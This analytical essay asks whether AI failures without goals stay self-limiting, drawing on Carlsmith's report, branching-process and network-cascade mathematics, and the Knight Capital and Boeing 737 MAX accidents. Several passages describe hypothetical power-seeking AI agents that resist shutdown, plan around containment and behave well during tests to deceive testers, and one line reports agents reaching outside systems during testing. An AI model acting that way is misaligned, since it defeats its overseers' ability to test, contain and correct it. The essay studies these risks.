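# Self-limiting and self-propagating failure in AI systems without goals

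## Failures, goals and containment

A self-limiting failure ends by itself or at the first barrier it meets. A blown fuse, for example, cuts power to only one circuit. A self-propagating failure produces more failures like itself until it runs out of targets. The distinction matters to the debate over AI risk because some writers hold that an accident with no agent behind it stays limited, since nothing in it looks for a way around the barriers people put up. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calls such damage "passive".

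Whether a failure stays contained depends largely on how it spreads and what is in place to stop it, not only on whether an agent is behind it. Many accidents without an agent are self-limiting, but computer worms make no plans either, and they have spread faster than anyone could contain them.

### Systems with and without goals

People loosely say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, so everyday use of the word doesn't distinguish agents from simple devices. Carlsmith uses a stricter test, which he calls agentic planning. A system meets it if it has a model of the world that links possible actions to their outcomes, and picks actions because the model predicts outcomes that rank well against some objective. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system can meet the test without anyone finding an explicit planning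 procedure inside it, as long as it comes close enough to this pattern that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming the pattern.

An agent, then, is a system that makes and carries out plans in this sense, and a system without goals is one that does not, whatever purpose its makers had for it. Carlsmith's examples of systems that are not agents include thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. The forest fire is the most useful example because it does tend fairly robustly towards an outcome. Much the same forest would burn if the fire started in any of a hundred places. But the fire has no model of the forest, and if it crosses a firebreak, that is because the wind happened to carry sparks over.

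Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". A designer could choose the rules so well that the robot reliably tidies the house. But the robot does not search for ways to get the house tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to find a new route when the usual one is blocked. If a door at the north end of the hallway is locked, the robot will follow its rule and walk into the door.

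Grace treats agency as a matter of degree. Her spectrum starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat with a better algorithm, then one that also operates the windows. Much further along, a machine upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Humans fall somewhere in between. She also doubts that a single scale captures everything people mean by "more agentic".

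Many of the AI systems in use in 2026 are easy to classify as having goals or not. A spam classifier, a recommender that ranks videos by predicted clicks, and a model that returns one answer to one question have no goals, because each turns an input into an output and stops. A coding agent has a goal, because it takes a task from a user, drafts a plan, runs commands, reads the results and changes the plan when a step fails.

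The same language model can be a classifier when it is called once to label an email and part of a system that plans when it runs in a loop with tools and a task. Carlsmith's standard allows for this, since he accepts that an agent can consist of many parts that do not plan, and that a system may plan only while it has a task. Under this standard, a system that only answers questions may still count as an agent if it plans its answers in pursuit of an objective, but writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a model an agent. A system's outputs may not reveal whether it plans. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft over long horizons, plans in the relevant sense, and he says much the same of models like GPT-3.

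A system can plan, by Carlsmith's definition, without being dangerous. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does this, but its model of the world covers only the board. He uses the term "strategic awareness" only for planners whose models are broad enough to cover the effects of, say, gaining more computing power or preventing a shutdown. An agent without that awareness can fail in much the same way as a system without goals, at least with respect to barriers outside its model.

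### Containment and scale

Containment is any barrier or human action that stops a failure from continuing or spreading. Examples include firebreaks, circuit breakers, quarantine wards, spending caps and an operator switching the system off. The distinction between agents and other systems matters most for containment, because an agent with a good enough model of the world can plan around a barrier. A system without goals makes no such plans, so if a barrier fails, the cause must be the load on it, chance, the number of attempts, or the people who maintain it.

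The size of a failure is separate from whether it spreads. Civilizational-scale harm threatens the functioning or recovery of human society as a whole, and many events that everyone would call disasters fall far below it. A *Book Review* for a university course quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who counted an enterprise as having "catastrophic potential" if it could kill hundreds of people in one blow. Carlsmith's threshold for "high-impact" harm is much higher, at more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. Even that is only a minimum for civilizational harm, because society can survive a global recession that costs more. In Carlsmith's own argument, the trillion-dollar mark comes one step before the disempowerment of humanity.

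### Complexity and coupling

Perrow studied how small failures get past containment. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misunderstood what was happening and a small local problem grew into a crisis that nearly caused a disastrous release of radiation. He traced such accidents to two properties of the system.

The first property is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see directly. A university is complex in this way. The second is tight coupling. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow lists the traits of a tightly coupled process. It allows no delays, runs in a fixed order, has only one method of reaching its goal and has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Rail transport is an example. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to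 Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) uses both cases to explain why neither property is enough by itself. The university is loosely coupled, so when a professor cannot teach, someone finds a replacement. The railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a mostly linear way that people can follow. Nuclear plants have both properties.

Failures are hard to contain in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity keeps people from understanding the failure and tight coupling leaves them no time to work it out. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning that they will happen given enough running time, not that they are frequent. He also argued that safety devices can make things worse, since each one adds complexity.

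In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that the theory's predictions do not match the record. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft rarely crash. Mining is low on his chart but has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to vague definitions and partly to his habit of grading whole industries. Air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample distance between aircraft. They add that Perrow considered only how likely an accident is and left out how much energy or hazardous material it could release, which is far less in a bakery than in a refinery, however complex the bakery is.

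These objections seem right, but they rule out only the idea that a technology has a fixed amount of complexity or coupling. The two properties themselves remain valid, and Leveson and colleagues themselves call Perrow's identification of them a substantial contribution. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. It accepts Perrow's finding that a system can fail while every component works as intended, but denies that the great industrial disasters were unforeseeable. It argues that people knew the hazards beforehand and organisations did not act on them.

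Bianchi and colleagues judged in January 2023 that AI systems were already highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products piped one model's output into another. Tool-using agents have since made this common. The paper's remedy is a screen that asks a person to confirm an operation before it runs, which restores some slack to the process.

### The reproduction number

Coupling is a qualitative description of how easily one failure leads to another. The reproduction number, R, quantifies this. In epidemiology, R is the average number of further cases that each case causes, and the same definition works for failures. If each overloaded machine brings down two others on average, R is 2. Engineers estimate the same quantity for cascading power cuts.

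Mummah, Hoff and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, use R to classify diseases that jump from animals to people. Where R lies between 0 and 1, each outbreak is self-limiting. Its average size follows from a short sum. The first case causes R more on average, each of those causes R more, which makes R² in the next generation, and so on:

S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

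Multiplying both sides by R gives the same series without its first term, so RS = S − 1, and therefore

S = 1/(1 − R).

At R = 0.5, a chain contains 2 failures on average, counting the first. At 0.9 it contains 10, and at 0.99 it contains 100. These averages assume that R stays constant across generations. All three chains are certain to end, but a self-limiting failure can still do a lot of damage, and when R is close to 1, a small rise in R greatly increases that damage.

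Individual chains also vary widely around the average. If each failure has many potential targets and a small, independent chance of hitting each one, the number of further failures it causes follows a Poisson distribution. At R = 0.9, about 41% of chains then stop at the first failure, while the standard deviation of the total number of failures is 30, three times the mean. Someone who watched only a few of these chains would probably conclude that the problem was trivial.

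Whether it is better to prevent failures or to contain them also depends on R. Mummah and colleagues compare a measure that cuts the number of new outbreaks with one that cuts transmission after an outbreak starts. The table applies their formula to halving new outbreaks and to halving transmission, and gives the average number of failures per chain that would have started with no measure in place.

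| R | No measure | Half as many chains start | R falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 1.82 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 1.98 |

Prevention and containment do equal good at R = 2/3. Prevention does more good below that value, while containment does more above it and much more near R = 1.

A failure's R can change with its surroundings. Measles spreads with an R of about 0.45 in places that have eliminated it, and Mummah and colleagues attribute the low figure to herd immunity. Without that immunity, the same virus causes epidemics. A failure that has always burned out may likewise have been stopped by barriers that somebody could remove.

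When R is above 1 the sum no longer settles to a finite value, and a chain can grow until targets run short. It need not, though. The first failure may happen to cause no others, or the few it causes may all come to nothing. Let q be the probability that a chain dies out. If the first failure causes k others, all k of the new chains have to die out as well, which has probability qᵏ. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

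q = e^(R(q − 1)),

and the answer is the smallest solution that is not negative. For R = 2, Xia (2025), in *The Branching Process*, puts it at 0.203. So a chain in which every failure causes two more on average still dies out about 20% of the time, and in two thirds of those cases it dies at the first step.

A chain of failures is more likely to die out when spread is uneven. If most failures cause no others and a few cause many, following a geometric distribution, Xia's figure for the chance of dying out at R = 2 is 0.5. One harmless episode is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. Dying out becomes much less likely once a failure has started several chains. With R = 2 and Poisson spread, ten independent chains all die out about once in eight million tries.

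When R is above 1, delaying containment greatly increases the number of failures. Mummah and colleagues calculate the effect of delay on outbreaks with R below 1, and the same reasoning works for faster ones provided that containment brings R below 1. For example, if a measure reduces R from 2 to 0.5 and is in place from the start, the average chain has 2 failures. If people apply the measure after three generations have spread unchecked, the average is 23, and after ten generations it is 3,071.

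## Why a failure with no agent behind it might burn out

The formulas for R apply equally to a worm, a forest fire and an escaped AI agent. Writers who expect accidents with no agent behind them to burn out add the claim that R tends to be low in such accidents, or that they soon run out of targets.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith worries mainly about AI agents that seek power, and he sets other AI failures aside because no agent would be working to keep the damage going. A plane crash or a reactor meltdown can do terrible damage in the same way. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up or stop from spreading, but it does not try to spread or avoid the clean-up, whereas an agent that sought power would, and it might be cleverer than the people who wanted to contain it.

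AI systems that do not seek power can still cause a lot of harm, but the harm is easier to limit because they have only the power they already hold and will not try to keep it when people step in. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His claim compares these systems with power-seeking ones and concerns only harms on that scale, so an accident that killed ten thousand people would not count against it.

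He also points out that an agent with bad objectives might behave well during a test in order to pass it, whereas planes, rockets and nuclear plants, however dangerous and complicated, never try to appear safer than they are. Engineers who work with passive technology can learn by trial and error, and most current technologies went through many crashes and explosions during their development.

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical tiny machines that copy themselves without limit) are a closer analogy to power-seeking agents than nuclear contamination is, although they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. When he discusses the consequences of mistakes, he notes that an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread rapidly and become harder to contain. He thinks a building that stores a virus able to kill almost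 everyone should be held to a stricter standard than bridges are, and should be able to survive a nuclear attack.

The concession matters because an engineered virus makes no plans. If it belongs with dangerous AI agents and not with planes, copying alone can make damage hard to contain. The footnote names what replicators lack but does not explain why lacking it would keep them contained. The argument is therefore much stronger for damage that does not copy itself.

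### Five premises

Carlsmith does not set the argument out step by step. To reach the conclusion that a failure without an agent stays limited, it needs something like these premises:

1. A system can harm only what it can already affect.
2. To do more harm than that, its failure has to get past barriers.
3. Only search finds new routes past barriers.
4. A system without goals does not search.
5. People notice the failure and act in time.

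Search here means comparing possible actions, or trying them out, and keeping the ones that lead to some result. Grace's household robot does none of this, so it keeps walking into the locked door. By contrast, AI agents reached outside systems during testing in July 2026.

The premise that a system can harm only what it already affects is false if "affects" covers only direct effects. A program that sets prices for one shop directly changes only that shop's prices, but if ten competitors run programs that copy those prices, a mistake also reaches the competitors and perhaps their suppliers. The premise is true if "affects" covers everything downstream, but then the limit it sets could be very high.

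Often no barriers stand between the failure and further harm, though the premise about barriers assumes that some do. A thousand machines with the same faulty part can fail in the same second without the failure spreading from one to another. Harm that builds up from many small uses doesn't have to pass a barrier either.

Load, chance and repeated attempts can all defeat a barrier, and selection among variants can find a way through without anyone searching, so the claim that only search finds new routes is not literally true. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that search finds them far faster than anything else does. A barrier that would hold for centuries against accidents might therefore hold for only an afternoon against an agent.

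The last premise, about people, does not follow from the other four. A system that will not resist being switched off is easier to stop once somebody tries, but that helps little if the damage is done within a minute, or if nobody recognises it as damage for ten years.

### How a catastrophe reaches everyone

Some support for the argument comes from a study of human extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. People try to prevent a catastrophe from starting, they respond before it becomes global, and if both fail, some may survive and rebuild. For a given risk, the probability of extinction is

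p = c · g · e,

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each is 10%. Then p is 0.1%. If an agent can plan around the response and hunt down survivors, and this raises g and e to 50%, p becomes 2.5%, or 25 times as high.

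Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways a catastrophe can become global. It may be large from the start, like an asteroid strike. It may grow by leverage, in a few very big steps, as when a handful of people in a chain of command start a nuclear war. Or it may cascade through many moderate steps, like an epidemic. They suggest that leverage points are more common in technology and social institutions than in nature because people design those systems to concentrate power or control.

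None of these routes requires an agent that wants a global catastrophe. Except in escalating conflicts, cascades normally grow without anyone deciding to make them worse, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect automation to create more opportunities for them by removing people from the loop. Cascades usually leave more time to respond than the other routes, but that advantage shrinks if the cascade is very fast, makes cooperation harder, or does not look dangerous at first, as with a disease that has a long incubation period. A cascade can also disable the response, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend, for example, that nobody keep the contingency plan for a power cut on a computer.

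Agency matters more in the final stage. To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe has to reach everyone, including submarine crews and isolated peoples. It can do so by being everywhere that people could live, as a toxin spread through the whole atmosphere would be, or by travelling with people, as a pandemic does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that otherwise we would have to be "extraordinarily unlucky" for it to reach everyone by chance. They set that possibility aside as too unlikely, so the remaining way is for an agent to deliberately try to reach everyone.

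This is good evidence that a localised accident will not kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that it will not cause harm on the scale of a civilisation. The remark about luck concerns only e, the step from global catastrophe to extinction, and a global catastrophe in their sense is already severe enough to threaten the future of civilisation. A catastrophe could also cause extinction without reaching everyone directly, by ruining the environment people need or destroying an ability they depend on. In one of their examples, a false alarm sets off a nuclear war, and the nuclear winter that follows kills the survivors.

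### Chance and adversaries

Computer security researchers have the most experience with the difference between accidents and opponents, and Carlsmith suggests that their field may be the closest parallel to testing an AI agent that wants to deceive its testers. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discuss cryptographic protocols, which are short exchanges of messages that identify users or authenticate transactions. People routinely find bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol may involve only two to five messages, because a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will. Anderson and Needham compare designing for this to programming a computer whose answers are wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call it Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's, which goes wrong without malice.

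A checksum shows the difference between random errors and deliberate changes. The sender calculates a 32-bit number from a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. If random noise scrambles everything, they match by luck about once in 4.3 billion times. Someone who wants to change the message can look up the formula, work out the right number for the new text and pass the check on the first attempt.

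With enough attempts, though, chance gets through as well. If each independent attempt has probability x of passing a barrier, the probability that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

After 4.3 billion scrambled messages, the chance that at least one has got through is about 63%. A home computer may never receive that many, but a network that handled a billion a day would let one through about every four days. So a barrier that is adequate for one machine may not be enough against the same accidents in a large network.

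### Random failure and targeted attack in networks

Network research has measured how much damage an adversary adds. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) removed nodes from simulated networks and measured how well the remaining nodes could still reach one another, using the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. They compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called "scale-free", most nodes had only a few links while a few hubs had very many.

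Albert and colleagues found that removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not lengthen the average path between nodes, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the evenly wired network, the choice of nodes made no substantial difference because there were no hubs.

They then repeated the test on a map of the real Internet with 6,209 nodes, each standing for a separately run network. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average path length, although this is more than seven times the failure rate of Internet routers at the time. Removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and at about 3% the network fell apart. A sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart after the most connected 6.7% were removed. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review, reports the same pattern in food webs, which hold together until about 95% of species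 are gone if the losses are random, but only until about 20% are gone if the best-connected species go first.

These results strongly support the idea that undirected failures do less damage than directed ones. But the "attacker" in the experiments was only a procedure that sorted nodes by their number of links, with no model of the world and no plans. Any process that tends to hit hubs, for whatever reason, will do similar damage.

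Failures that spread along links are such a process. In the scale-free model, the share of nodes with exactly k links is approximately

P(k) = 2m²/k³,

where m is the number of links that each node has when it joins the network. With 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, m is 2. Adding up the shares shows that about 1% of nodes have 20 or more links. But a failure that travels along a randomly chosen link is more likely to arrive at a node that has many of them. The chance of arriving at a node with k links is k·P(k) divided by the average number of links, which gives m/k². Adding up again, the failure arrives at a node with 20 or more links about 10% of the time. It is ten times as likely to hit a hub as a failure that strikes at random, without any information about where the hubs are.

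These experiments also don't show whether a loss will grow. When Albert and colleagues removed a node, no other node failed as a result. They measured only how much connection survives a given loss.

### Networks that depend on each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled losses that do grow. They considered two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them and run on their electricity. In the basic model, every node depends on exactly one partner in the other network. A node stops working if its partner fails or if it is cut off from the main connected part of its own network.

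The cascade starts when a random share of the power stations fails, which also stops their partner computers. The losses cut some of the surviving stations off from the main grid. Those stations stop, and so do the computers that depend on them. The gaps in the computer network then cut more computers off from its main part. Their partner stations stop too, which opens new gaps in the grid. The failure goes back and forth between the two networks until nothing more breaks off or nothing is left. The 2010 paper *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* gives an example in which one failed power station leads to a blackout across more than half of the system.

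The mathematics explains why the collapse is sudden. Let s be the share of nodes that survive the first random failure, a the average number of links per node, and W the share that is still working at the end. In a single randomly wired network, a node works if it survived and if at least one of its links leads to the working part. The chance that none of them does is e^(−aW), so

W = s(1 − e^(−aW)).

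In a coupled pair with the same average number of links, a node needs a connection to the working part in both networks, and the expression in brackets is squared:

W = s(1 − e^(−aW))².

When W is small, the expression in brackets is close to aW, so the right side of the single-network equation is about saW. This shrinks in proportion to W, so the working part can dwindle gradually to nothing as sa falls to 1. For the coupled pair, the right side is about sa²W², which is much smaller than W when W is small. A small working part therefore cannot sustain itself, and the system either keeps a large one or loses everything. Buldyrev and colleagues find that the coupled pair collapses when sa falls below about 2.455, whereas a single network lasts until sa reaches 1.

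The table solves both equations for very large networks with four links per node on average.

| Nodes lost at random | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

After a random loss of 38%, more than a third of the coupled system still works, but losing one more percentage point destroys the rest. In a single network, the same extra loss makes almost no difference.

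Coupling also removes the protection that hubs give against random failure. A typical scale-free network, if very large, keeps a connected core however many nodes fail at random. But in one coupled pair of such networks that Buldyrev and colleagues analyzed, randomly removing about 25% of nodes was enough to cause complete collapse. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node does.

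The course of the cascade weakens the premise that people notice and act in time. Near the threshold, losses slow and the system appears to settle before it either stabilises or collapses completely. In simulations with 128,000 nodes per network, Buldyrev and colleagues found that runs with the same settings could end either way, depending on small random differences. An operator who saw the failures slow could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the cascade was ending.

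The model makes collapse easier than it usually is in practice. Real power stations often have backup controls, and control centres have batteries, so losing a partner does not always stop a node. Even without backups, the evenly wired pair survives a random loss of more than a third of its nodes. The model is still a counterexample to the general claim that a random failure can bring down a whole system only if something steers it. A large enough random loss can do so in systems whose parts depend strongly on each other.

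### Output that searches

The remaining objection is to the premise that a system without goals does not search. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that a system may have no goals but argues that it can still produce something that searches. The post describes an imaginary language model that has no wants, has no memory between questions, and can sustain only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The owner asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short program.

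The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code. The model wrote this program because its training had made it good at finding effective answers, and a program that tries many approaches is an effective answer. It did not write it because it wanted paperclips or wanted to become an agent. If somebody ran the program, it might crash or place a few unwanted orders. In the post's worst case, some of the generated programs start to improve the others, and a search for paperclips develops around the model, although there is none inside it.

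In the story, the owner reads the program but does not run it. The post concedes that this makes the model look much safer than an agent, which might work to get its code run. A reader might also object that very good answers are mostly harmless. One commenter gives the example of an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, which is just a number on paper. The post's author replies that this answer is safe because the question allows so few kinds of answer. A request for the best way to get something done in the world allows many more.

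Another commenter objects that the story separates planning from action too cleanly, because carrying out a real plan requires continued thinking. The author replies that the program does this by calling the model again for each new step. That seems right for this example, but the story does not show that such a loop would work well enough to be dangerous, and it relies on a model that can write reliable code and recover from its own errors.

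The objection does not quite refute the premise, because once the program runs, the program and the model together pursue an objective by making and carrying out plans, so any accident that follows has an agent behind it. But it makes the premise much less useful for judging whether a product is safe, since the same model can fall on either side of Carlsmith's line depending on whether somebody runs its output. In the story, the only barrier is a person who reads the code first. A commenter on the post predicted that somebody would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button, and coding agents now routinely run the code that models write.

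## Automated processes that ran until people stopped them

The argument that accidents without an agent stay limited depends on people noticing a failure and acting in time. People noticed almost at once that something was wrong at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 and aboard two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Knight still lost more than $460 million from a fault that ran for about 45 minutes, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

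### Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of its orders reached the exchanges through a router called SMARS, which took a "parent" order and sent out one or more "child" orders to fill it, depending on how many shares were available. The fullest account of the failure is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

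The fault began with a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded for a parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because the feature was not in use.

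In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" selected the new programme on servers with the new code, but still selected Power Peg on any server without it. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring one to do so.

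On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent out child orders continuously, without counting what had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but no link passed this on to the router. From 212 parent orders, the router produced about 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, which is about 19,000 trades per parent order and 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

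### Noticing without understanding

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so operators were not overriding a safeguard out of habit.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the positions were coming from. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits that applied, and lagged during heavy trading.

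The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic cut-off at that level would almost certainly have worked, because the router could not search for another route to the market. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would almost certainly have worked too, but Knight had no such check. This part of the case fits the argument well, because a simple barrier would have been enough.

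Knight's technology staff had to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, a sensible reaction to trouble on the first day of a new release. But orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", and Power Peg was still present on those seven servers, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. If incoming orders were split equally among the servers, the faulty code went from handling one eighth of them to handling all of them.

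The engineers had reversed the change to the code but not the change to the flag. They also followed the usual troubleshooting rule of looking first at whatever has changed, which misled them because the faulty server was the one where nothing had changed.

### What bounded the loss

Nothing in the router would have ended the run, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The loss kept growing until people stopped the orders and dealt with the positions. But several features of the failure kept it from being worse.

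The unwanted trades did not generate new parent orders, and the fault did not copy itself between servers. Engineers spread it to the other seven while trying to fix it. The damage therefore grew roughly in proportion to time, apart from a jump after the attempted fix, rather than multiplying like a chain with R above 1. At an even rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. Shares bought by mistake also keep most of their value, so the final loss was only about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. The orders did not resume once stopped, whereas an overload can keep a failure going after its original cause is gone.

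The fault stayed inside Knight, but it affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. As the argument holds, a system can harm only what it can already affect, but a router connected to a stock exchange can affect everyone who trades there.

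Carlsmith expects engineers to learn from the failures of passive technology by trial and error, and Knight had a chance to do so. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend disaster drill to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In 2013 the firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case over the later failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against such errors.

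### A function that kept pushing the nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it to improve the aircraft's handling when a pilot is flying manually with the flaps up and at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set it off.

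With a working sensor, the function is part of an ordinary feedback loop. The nose comes down, the measured angle falls, and the function stops. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, engineers replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX on 28 October 2018 with one that read 21 degrees too high, and their installation test did not detect the error. The reading could then stay high even after the nose had come down. A thermostat with its sensor stuck at 10 degrees would likewise keep heating a room, however often someone opened the windows.

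The pilots could interrupt MCAS with electric trim switches, which move the stabiliser back, but MCAS started again about five seconds after they let go if the reading was still high. On Lion Air flight 610 the next morning, KNKT's timeline shows one activation soon after take-off, when the flaps first came up, and 26 more in the last six and a half minutes, about one every 15 seconds. Quartz's *Lion Air’s deadly flight was a 13-minute struggle between man and machine* quotes a former Boeing engineer, Peter Lemme, who also counted 26.

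While the captain was flying, the crew countered 21 MCAS activations in a row. The recorded trim stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, on a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers mean nose up. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who also trimmed against MCAS but for shorter periods. The trim was at 5.4 units when the next activation began.

| Activation began (UTC) | MCAS, nose down | First officer, nose up | Last trim value recorded |
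|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |

The last activation began at 23:31:53, a second before the flight data recorder stopped. All 189 people on board died.

MCAS had no plan to defeat the crew and no record of what they had done. It could undo their work because it repeated the same movement and their corrections had to keep pace. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by d units and the pilots restore a fraction f of the movement. After n rounds the aircraft has lost

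L = n · d · (1 − f).

If d is 2 units and the pilots restore 90% each time, they lose only 0.2 units per round, which they might easily overlook. After 25 rounds they have lost 5 units, about as much as flight 610 lost in its last minute. The formula is simplified, because a quick pilot can cut an activation short, but it explains how many nearly adequate corrections can still end in failure.

### The switch that worked

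The pilots could stop MCAS for good with two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim so that MCAS can't move the stabiliser. A different crew, flying the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before, had used the switches, flown on to Jakarta and landed safely.

The crew reported some of the malfunctions afterwards, but did not mention that they had used the switches or that the stick shaker, a device that warns of a stall, had been active throughout the flight. KNKT's list of contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, includes this omission because it left the mechanics and the next crew without the information. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), KNKT also faulted Lion Air's maintenance staff for not grounding the aircraft. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training covered MCAS. The first crew had contained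 the failure completely on their flight, but what they learned did not reach the crew who needed it about eight hours later.

After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive about repeated nose-down trim, and Ethiopian Airlines recorded a change to its flight manual. On 10 March 2019 the airline's flight 302, a 737 MAX, took off from Addis Ababa. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) records that the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3.

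MCAS activated four times on this flight. The first activation lasted nine seconds and left the trim at 2.1 units, compared with 5.6 at take-off. The captain trimmed up for about two seconds, and five seconds later MCAS activated again. He trimmed up for nine seconds, and the first officer suggested the cutout switches, which they used at once. The third activation came on schedule, but the stabiliser did not move because the switches had cut off MCAS's control of it. Like Grace's household robot at a locked door, MCAS had no other way to continue.

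That did not save the aircraft, because the switches also cut off the pilots' electric trim. The stabiliser was stuck at 2.3 units, so the nose was still heavy. The crew had to pull on the controls with an average force of 94 pounds for about two and a half minutes. The first officer tried to trim manually and reported that it was not working. Meanwhile, the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

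The crew then turned the switches back on, presumably to get their electric trim back, and made two short nose-up inputs. About five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the trim from 2.3 units to 1. As at Knight, a reasonable attempt to recover had allowed the fault to take effect again. The recordings ended 23 seconds after the fourth activation began, and all 157 people on board died.

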